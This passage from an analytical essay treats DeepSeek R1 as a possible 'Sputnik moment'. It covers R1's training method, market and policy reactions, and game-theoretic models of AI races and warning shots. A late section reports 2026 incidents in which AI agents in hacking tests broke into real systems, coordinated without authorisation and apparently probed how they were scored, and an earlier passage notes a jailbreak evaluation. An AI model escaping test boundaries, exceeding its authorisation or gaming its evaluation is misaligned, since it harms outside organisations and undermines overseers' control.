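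Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, likewise wrote that week that efficiency gains were to be expected. Amodei concluded that V3 was the real innovation and "should have made people take notice a month ago". But he thought it was unprecedented and geopolitically significant that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese.

### What DeepSeek added

OpenAI had shown with o1 that a language model could reason well, but it had not published the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek published its own training method and let users see R1's full reasoning.

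Its researchers started from V3's base model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics with a numerical answer or code that had to pass tests. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward r, which gave equal weight to being correct and to following the required format. The researchers then compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

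advantage of an attempt = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that all 16 attempts follow the format, so they differ only in correctness, and that 4 are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write attempts like the correct ones and less likely to write attempts like the wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

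The researchers did not show this first model, R1-Zero, any human examples of reasoning. During training, its score on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began writing longer answers and going back over its mistakes. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The researchers therefore added thousands of readable examples at the start of R1's training, a round of training on about 800,000 selected answers, and a second round of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

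| Test | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

These are DeepSeek's own figures, except that it took o1's from OpenAI. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. It was a successful copy of something that already existed, which is how Amodei describes it. He expected several companies to do the same, because reinforcement learning on reasoning was so new that spending a million dollars on it could bring huge gains. He was right, since another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model with similar mathematics scores on the same day as R1. Moonshot did not publish the weights, and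 few people outside the field noticed.

On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have "distilled" OpenAI's models, meaning trained on their answers, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Some of those answers may well have got into V3's training data. But distillation doesn't easily explain R1-Zero's improvement, because at that stage the model learned from its own attempts. Researchers at Berkeley also reproduced the effect within days, for about 30 dollars, in a small model that played an arithmetic game.

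R1's price was also new. DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Some people thought the low price was a trick. Neal Khosla, an entrepreneur whose father was an early investor in OpenAI, called the company a "psyop" that was faking its costs to make American AI unprofitable. But R1's licence let anybody run or change the model, so other companies could run it on rented chips and find out what it cost to serve.

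*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* also describes OpenAI's o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model released on 31 January, as a response to R1. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini on 20 December and planned to release it around the end of January. An American company was therefore already planning to release a cheap reasoning model, although o3-mini cost about twice as much as R1.

| Audience | What they could already know | What R1 and its first week added |
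|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading laboratories | o1's results, V3's cost, the November preview | A working recipe that needs no human examples of reasoning |
| Other developers | o1 as an expensive service | A comparable model they could run and alter themselves |
| Investors | All the published figures, which few had studied | A reason to doubt forecasts of chip sales, and a sign that others doubted them |
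| Officials | Chinese companies were close behind American ones | A Chinese company had matched a leading American model in some fields within months |
| The general public | ChatGPT and similar American products | China had a free rival |

### What investors took from it

Share prices suggest that investors, unlike most politicians, took R1 as a sign that AI would become cheaper, which is bad for companies that sell the chips and good for those that use AI. If they had concluded that China was winning, the large American AI companies should have fallen with Nvidia. In Taboga's figures, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, lost only 2.1% and Meta gained 1.9%. An index of American-listed chip companies lost 9.1%. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American firms well placed to use generative AI did 1.2% better than less exposed firms around the release.

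Jefferies, an investment bank, called the release "evolution, not revolution" and considered the reaction overdone, Fortune (2025) reported. In Morningstar's *AI stock rout*, an analyst kept his estimate of Nvidia's value at $130 a share because he expected companies to keep buying all the chips they could. The shares had fallen from about $143 at Friday's close to about $118 at Monday's, so by his estimate they went from overpriced to underpriced.

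On Tuesday Nvidia regained almost 9%, which left it about 10% below Friday's price. In July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. Its revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later. Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026.

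Amodei had called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" for much the same reason. He argued that companies would spend any savings on training better models, because better models are worth so much. Nvidia's later sales showed that the investors who sold their shares were wrong about the demand for chips, but they weren't necessarily foolish, since they had to judge a risk with little information.

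A later Chinese release shows how much the claim about cost had mattered. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the American leaders but had a price not far below theirs. Taboga compares the two market reactions:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
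| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese) | not listed | −17.1% |

After Kimi K3, the heaviest losses fell on Chinese companies that sold similar models and had few other products. Investors apparently saw the model as one more competitor rather than news about how much computing AI needs. Taboga warns against reading the figures as effects of the models alone. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

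### One model, several conclusions

Amodei used R1 to argue for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He reasoned that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that well-enforced controls were the only way to stop China from getting them. He thought the controls mattered more if Chinese companies could do more with each chip. But he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, before R1 came out, and his company, Anthropic, would gain if its Chinese competitors had less computing power.

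Others drew the opposite conclusion. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* treats R1 as a sign that the controls failed because they pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* similarly suggests that American curbs may have encouraged innovation, though it attributes this to the CHIPS Act, a law that mainly subsidises chip factories in the United States. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips in China, called the controls a failure in May 2025.

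R1 is weak evidence for either side of the debate over export controls. The H800 was legal to export to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought its 2,048 training chips legally whether or not the controls were well designed, and the model would have been about equally likely in both cases. Heim also wrote that controls take years to have their full effect, because companies keep using the chips they already own. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave better evidence in a 2024 interview when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This suggests that the controls were a real constraint, but they may also have made his engineers more efficient.

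In March 2025 OpenAI used DeepSeek to argue for lighter regulation. It told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for protection from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Following fifty sets of state rules might well slow American developers, but R1 was not evidence of this, because DeepSeek had caught up with companies that were still mostly unregulated.

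R1 was better evidence for the case for open models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that the lesson was that open models were overtaking closed ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. "Overtaking" was too strong, but R1 had shown that an open model could match closed ones on some tests. Sam Altman said at the end of January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 the company released two. In this case R1 seems to have changed what a competitor did.

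### Which policies came after the crash

Several measures that look like responses to R1 are older than the crash.

| Date | Measure | Could the alarm have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | President Biden's government issues a rule limiting chip exports to most countries | No, it came before R1 |
| 20 January | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | No, his party had promised this in 2024 |
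| 21 January | Trump and OpenAI announce Stargate, a private plan to spend up to 500 billion dollars on data centres | No, it came six days before the crash |
| 23 January | A new executive order calls for an AI Action Plan within 180 days | No |
| 31 January | Texas bans DeepSeek's app from state devices | Yes |
| April | The government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Partly |
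| May | The government drops Biden's export rule | Probably not |
| July | The White House publishes the Action Plan, and Nvidia says it may sell the H20 in China again | In part of the plan's content |
| December | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government | Probably not |

The bans are the clearest effect. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app at the end of January, Australia banned it from government devices in February, and South Korea temporarily suspended new downloads. Officials mostly cited data security, since the app sent users' conversations to servers in China. Earlier bans on the Chinese video app TikTok gave them a template. The bans did not stop anyone from running the open weights on a computer in their own country.

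The H20 is harder to classify. Nvidia had designed it for China after the H800 became illegal to export. Within days of the crash, reporters learned that Trump's officials were discussing limits on the chip, and leading members of the House committee on China called for them. Biden's officials had considered the same step, so R1 probably helped an existing proposal along. But the government reversed its decision to restrict the H20 within three months, and by the end of the year it was ready to allow a much stronger chip. Trade negotiations with China and lobbying by Nvidia explain these changes better than R1 does.

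The order of 23 January had set a deadline for the Action Plan, so the White House would have published a plan that summer even without R1. R1 may have influenced its contents. In the plan, the White House encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, partly so that other countries would not build on Chinese ones, and told the government to evaluate Chinese models. Sputnik had similarly affected the education act by changing which subjects got the money.

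Public spending did not respond to R1 as it had to Sputnik in 1958. After Sputnik, Congress more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting that budget by more than half, though Congress rejected most of the cut. Private companies spent heavily on AI that year, but they had been planning to do so before they heard of R1.

### Whether the label fits

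On 27 January Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The columnist Fareed Zakaria also made the comparison with Sputnik. Supporters of the label can point out that a rival country's success surprised the American public and upset a widespread belief that America was ahead. Hetzner writes that R1 "destroys the myth that China can only copy the West". R1 is a poor counterexample to that myth because it reproduced what o1 had done, and V3 would have been a better one.

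The comparison with Sputnik fails in other ways. The Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957, while DeepSeek was following OpenAI. The Soviets also kept their rocket secret, but DeepSeek published its model and its method, so competitors could test the model and copy the method within days. A private company made R1 without any known order from the state, though Amodei stressed that the company was subject to the Chinese government's authority.

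R1 partly fits CSIS's stricter definition of a Sputnik moment, which requires either a secret American lead or an overreaction that leads to useful policies. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still notably ahead of DeepSeek's model in many tests, including Anthropic's internal ones, and OpenAI had a cheaper reasoning model ready. It is much more doubtful that useful policies followed.

Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he had campaigned against AI regulation and for open models. R1 suited both campaigns. He may have been sincere, but he was also an availability entrepreneur in Kuran and Sunstein's sense.

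### Later tests of the alarm

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek prompted by the Action Plan. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. When the evaluators used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

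The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance, so the department was not a neutral judge. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so R1 could have been as good as o1 in January and still well behind GPT-5 by September. The evaluation still counts against the prediction that DeepSeek was about to take the lead and the idea that it had a lasting price advantage.

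Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models have changed surprisingly little. In January 2025 Amodei put V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older. A year later Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Taboga reports that when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, it came third on a widely used index of AI models, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Before that, the best open-weight model had been about five points below the best closed one. Chinese companies have stayed close without overtaking, roughly as one would have expected from V3's position in December 2024.

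The worry about cheap open models has proved better founded. On OpenRouter, the share of use going to the closed models of the four leading American companies fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Use of those models still grew almost fortyfold, but total use there grew much faster. OpenRouter attracts developers who switch easily between models, so the change is probably smaller among large companies, which also pay for support, security and legal guarantees.

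DeepSeek has not alarmed the public in the same way since. Huynh and colleagues followed discussion of five families of AI models on Bluesky from January 2025 to August 2026. Discussion of DeepSeek reached the highest peak of any family when R1 launched, then fell to a low level. It had no comparable revival, even though DeepSeek released V4, its next generation of models, during this period. By then people expected strong, cheap Chinese models, so V4 was less of a surprise, whatever its quality.

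*Beyond Sputnik* (People's Daily Online, 2026), published in July 2026 by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, rejects the comparison with Sputnik as a product of "Cold War mentality". It prefers the term "DeepSeek Moment", for innovation meant to benefit all humanity rather than to outcompete rivals. DeepSeek's publication of its weights gives this some support, since the Soviets never shared the plans of their rocket. But the article's opening list of Chinese breakthroughs includes hypersonic systems, a field known mainly for its weapons. The article also complains of "arbitrary chip restrictions", which Beijing would find it easier to get lifted if Americans stopped thinking of Chinese AI as another Sputnik.

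## What turns a shock toward a race or toward restraint

Americans mostly saw Sputnik as a sign that they were behind a rival, and Three Mile Island as a sign that nuclear power was unsafe. The difference matters because speeding up helps against a rival but usually makes a dangerous technology more dangerous.

The event only partly determines whether people see a race or a hazard. Sputnik came from a known rival and hurt nobody, so few people could have seen it as a hazard. ChatGPT prompted both a commercial race and calls for caution. Americans read R1 mainly as news about China, although they could also have worried that anyone could now run a capable model with weak safeguards.

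### Hurrying or taking care

Suppose two countries are racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and one of them has to choose between hurrying and taking care. To that country, winning is worth 1, a safe win by the rival is worth v, and a disaster that ruins both countries is worth 0. Its v is near 1 if it thinks it could live comfortably with the rival's success, and near 0 if it expects a victorious rival to conquer it.

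If the country hurries, it wins with probability 0.8, and if it takes care, with probability 0.5. Disaster follows a hurried win 30% of the time and a careful win 10% of the time. The rival hurries in any case. These numbers are invented, but they give a definite answer:

value of hurrying = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7v = 0.56 + 0.14v

value of care = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7v = 0.45 + 0.35v

Care is better only if v is above 0.52. Suppose a shock shows that the rival is stronger than the country thought, which cuts the country's chances of winning to 0.7 if it hurries and 0.3 if it takes care. Or suppose a shock shows that the technology is more dangerous, so that a hurried win by either side leads to disaster 50% of the time.

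| | Value of hurrying | Value of care | When care is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.56 + 0.14v | 0.45 + 0.35v | v above 0.52 |
| Rival shock | 0.49 + 0.21v | 0.27 + 0.49v | v above 0.79 |
| Hazard shock | 0.40 + 0.10v | 0.45 + 0.25v | At every v from 0 to 1 |
| Both at once | 0.35 + 0.15v | 0.27 + 0.35v | v above 0.40 |

A country with a v of 0.6 would take care before the rival shock and hurry after it. The hazard shock alone makes every country careful, but adding the rival shock undoes much of this, and a country with a v of 0.3 goes back to hurrying.

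These results depend on how the shocks change the numbers. If p and q are the chances of winning by hurrying and by taking care, and a and b are the risks of disaster after a hurried and a careful win, then:

threshold for v = 1 − [q / (p − q)] × [(a − b) / (1 − a)]

The rival shock encourages hurrying here because it lowers q and widens the gap between p and q. But a country that found itself hopelessly behind might gain almost nothing by hurrying. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.15, the threshold falls to 0.14. Bad news about a rival can therefore also make a country more careful.

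The hazard shock encourages care only because it leaves the risk after a careful win at 10%. If it also raised that risk to 40%, the threshold would be 0.67, higher than before any shock. People who conclude from an accident that precautions hardly work have less reason to take them. So a warning shot is more likely to lead to restraint if safety researchers can show that going slower would reduce the danger.

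Another assumption in the example is that the rival always hurries. Suppose instead that both countries could agree to take care, and that the leader's chance of winning stayed at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.2. The leader would then get 0.72 + 0.18v, which is more than either of its options in the original race gives it, whatever the value of v. But the rival could raise its chance from 0.2 to 0.5 by secretly hurrying, and it would gain from this unless its v was above 0.63. The rival therefore has the stronger temptation to cheat, and the leader has a reason to insist on inspection.

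### What published models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the same payoffs, with v written as 1 minus the "enmity" between teams. In its model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

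They compared what happens when teams know different things about each other. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| v = 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a small lead drops most of its precautions. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous in the top row, but private knowledge is worse in the bottom row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. Ignorance is safest in both rows, so Armstrong and colleagues describe information about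 capabilities as a hazard.

A satellite launch makes a capability public, so on this account the danger depends on what it reveals about the gap. But in their model the better team always wins, and real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a "decisiveness" parameter m, which sets how reliably a lead in performance turns into victory. With k₁ and k₂ as the two countries' performance after subtracting safety:

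chance that country 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In the plotted case, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning, is above about 6. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time when m is 6, compared with 52% when m is 1. Countries have little reason to cut corners for a small lead if it does little to improve their chances. Public information then does more good, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less.

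Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example of a public demonstration between close competitors, which their model predicts will be risky. Eisenhower had years of warning and lacked mainly the date, so their statement that the launch caught American policymakers by surprise is too simple. The space race illustrates how a public success can intensify competition, but it is an odd example of a race in which haste risks a shared disaster. It is little help in testing how competition affects safety, because a failed satellite launch endangers hardly anyone outside the launch site.

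The effect of a gap between rivals also depends on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a country that is behind and only moderately hostile holds back a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A politician who responds to a shock by calling the rival an enemy may therefore increase the danger without changing anyone's estimate of the rival's technology.

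Tan, in whose basic model the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the race, reaches an even bleaker conclusion about warning shots when each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If the loser gets no share of the prize, a player deploys once the prize is worth more than:

[I − D × (π_own − π_rival)] / π_own

Suppose deployment costs 10 and a player gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe. If it gives the rival's system 60% too, it deploys when the prize is at least 16.7, however large the loss from a disaster would be. If it gives the rival's system only 50%, the threshold falls to 8.3 when that loss is 50 and to zero when it is 100. When each player trusts its own system more than its rival's, a disaster that made both more afraid would therefore speed up the race, because each would want to stop the other from going first. Tan finds this reasoning in public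 statements by the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

The worked example gives a different result because the country in it can take care and still win. Care reduces the overall chance of disaster from 30% to 20%, so the size of the disaster matters. If disaster were valued below −1.1 instead of at 0, care would be better at every v, even without a shock. Tan's players compare deploying now with letting the rival deploy at the same moment. Both systems are equally safe in his basic model, so holding back does not reduce the risk. That may be a fair description of the last days of a race, but it is a poor one of the years before it. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND model of the period before a race begins, in which players can settle on cooperation if the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

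Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk can stop a race that has already begun. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster would end profits that the firms are already earning. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither firm would change on its own. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge. At high risk, keeping pace is the only equilibrium.

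Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and safety advances half as fast as racing firms do. If the risk of disaster is constant once firms get ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that when this risk exceeds 5% a year, both firms do better if they both advance only as fast as safety does than if they both race. Each firm must still trust the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh show that this is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

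An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines trust more closely. In its model, each firm chooses once when to stop developing for good, and may suspect that its rival will never stop. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Detecting more quickly whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse at first, because it tempts each firm to wait and see. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

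In these models, a warning shot leads to restraint if it persuades both sides that going slower reduces the danger, and if each can check that the other is slowing down. Most accidents do little to make checking easier. Governments or companies have to build the tools for it, and they need people with the expertise to do so.

### Scientists in the White House

Sputnik led to a pause in nuclear testing, even though hardly anyone saw it as a hazard. In 1957 the US government already had a committee of scientific advisers, but it was part of a defence mobilisation agency and its advice seldom reached the president. On nuclear tests, Eisenhower heard mainly from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and from weapons scientists such as Edward Teller, who wanted the tests to continue.

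On 15 October 1957, eleven days after the launch, Eisenhower met the committee. Its chairman, the physicist Isidor Rabi, urged him to appoint a full-time science adviser. In November Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. These changes cost very little and came while officials were planning ARPA and NASA.

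Killian's advisers soon considered a test ban. The physicist Hans Bethe led a panel on whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, and in April 1958 the advisers concluded that a ban would be to the country's advantage, partly because it would help preserve the American lead in warhead design. This argument made restraint easier to accept for a president under pressure to compete with the Soviet Union.

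Eisenhower then proposed technical talks to Khrushchev. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. They agreed that a network of about 170 stations on land and 10 ships could identify most tests down to 5 kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty negotiations on 31 October. After two more Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

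Historians explain the committee's influence somewhat differently. Zuoyue Wang stresses its members' scepticism about technology and their willingness to tell the president what a new weapon could not do. Benjamin Greene argues that Eisenhower had wanted a test ban for years but that his earlier advisers had persuaded him it was technically unwise. The two accounts fit together well. If Greene is right, the new advisers only had to remove an objection to a test ban the president already wanted.

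The committee was one of several causes of the moratorium. Fear of radioactive fallout had been growing since an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and the Soviet Union announced its own suspension of tests in March 1958. Data from American underground tests soon showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and disputes over inspection delayed a treaty. The treaty of 1963 still allowed underground tests.

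Sputnik also raised the standing of scientists who favoured more weapons. Teller was the first witness at Senator Johnson's hearings in November 1957. If Eisenhower had chosen an adviser who shared Teller's views, the same satellite might have led to more nuclear tests. Which scientists gained access to the president therefore mattered at least as much for testing as anything people learned from the launch.

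### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of agents had taken part and had coordinated without authorisation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

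These events provided more new evidence than Sputnik did. Researchers already knew that AI models could hack computers and sometimes cheated on tests, but they learned that leading companies could fail to keep their agents inside a test, and that large numbers of agents could work together on something their developers had not asked for. The intrusions are weaker evidence about what such agents would do in ordinary use, because the agents' task in the tests was to attack something. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face case had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

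The intrusions were easy to frame as a hazard because American companies' own agents had caused them and no foreign rival was involved. The main responses came within about ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Did it limit the speed of development? |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run until 28 August | Yes, for a few weeks |
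| August | Anthropic suspends some cyber tests and riskier kinds of training | Partly, for several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | No, but it called for a slower pace |
| September | Computer scientists sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No, but it asked for the means to do so |
| Late September | After another incident, OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Yes, until it was confident in new safeguards |
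| 25 September | The United States announces an AI incident channel and a dialogue with China | No |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No |

The intrusions explain only part of this. OpenAI was also preparing to release a model that it rated as a critical cyber risk, which would have needed stronger safeguards anyway. Amodei had wanted a slower pace before July. In January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The summer's events probably changed what Amodei expected others to accept more than what he wanted. His competitors Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI all soon voiced support, which fits this explanation.

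In his essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. This objection deserves weight because a speed limit would be easier for those companies to accept than for the ones trying to catch them.

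Trump accepted much less than Amodei had asked for. In the accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention how fast companies develop AI. A few days before the signing, Trump had said that the United States would not slow down, and on the day itself he promised never to "stifle" AI.

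Gan tests the accord in a model of three competing AI companies, each dividing its computing power among research, safety and customers. If they race, each puts half of it into research, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that set the research share to serve the companies' joint interest would lengthen this stage to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%.

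A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less. If it cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. Audits could help by making companies put more into safety. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, but the companies would give up some of the extra safety by raising their research share to 75%.

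These figures illustrate an argument and do not forecast the accord's effects. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. Audits alone would also bring a large benefit if they lowered the chance from 75% to 54%. A more reliable conclusion is that a company has the same reason to hurry after signing the accord as before.

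In 1958 Eisenhower's new advisers came mostly from universities and did not profit from nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the heads of competing companies signed an agreement with the president, while most of the scientists who wanted a slower pace had to make their case in an open letter. This may help explain why the agreement covers safety controls but not the pace of development, though Trump's own views are probably the larger reason.

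The scientists asked for work like that of the Geneva conference, because governments can't enforce a limit on AI development unless they can detect violations. The dialogue with China could lead to such talks, and the two governments planned another exchange by November. Detection may be harder than it was for nuclear tests, which send waves through the ground. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

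### Whether the race is real

Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down is that the United States is in a race with China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that Americans had largely created the story of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that there was little evidence that China's government was trying to build it first.

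Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, largely agree. They quote Americans who treat the race as an established fact. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They write that China, by contrast, "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

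AI companies have used competition with China to ask for lighter regulation, as OpenAI did after R1. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that technologists use a "purported" arms race to justify lower safety standards for military AI. It contrasts them with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and developed methods for judging how much risk from nuclear power the public should accept. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people while the United States was in a real nuclear arms race. His example is a strong argument against the view that a race excuses a country from setting safety limits, whether or not China is racing. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the rival framing without adopting the usual hazard framing, because they are equally sceptical of warnings that AI could end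 humanity.

People who think the rivalry is real also have good evidence. China's 2017 plan aimed at world leadership in AI, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders. Several of these Chinese companies depend on chips that the American government is trying to deny them. A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Beijing's denials that it is racing are weak evidence, because a government racing in secret would probably make them too.

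But this evidence shows only that Chinese companies compete hard with American ones and that their government wants a strong AI industry, which is a narrower claim than Trump's. A government can want a strong AI industry without running a crash programme to build superintelligence before anyone else. Such a programme would need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so it would be hard to hide completely. Similarly, the CIA could not find the construction workers that 500 Soviet missiles would have needed. The lack of clear signs of such a programme counts against a Chinese race to superintelligence, though not decisively, since ordinary commercial data centres could serve the same purpose.

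Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore seems mostly right about superintelligence, but "race" also covers a commercial contest that he could not dismiss as an American invention. His claim could also become less true. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If American officials act on a mistaken belief about China, the Chinese government may respond by starting the programme they feared. The suboptimal arming that followed the missile gap may have provoked the later Soviet build-up in the same way.

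American companies would still race each other even if the question of what China is doing were settled. Gan's three companies race for commercial leadership without any foreign competitor, and Google hurried to release a chatbot in 2023 because of OpenAI. A rule binding all American companies would slow this race, but the fear of losing to China is one of the main objections to such a rule.

Politicians still spoke of an AI race in December 2026, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. In a Time article titled *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote that if there was a race, its finish line had to be "creating economic opportunity for all Americans". A Chinese company could release the best model in the world without preventing the United States from reaching that goal. In the worked example, a country that defined winning as Kelly does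 would have a higher v, and so a stronger reason to take care.
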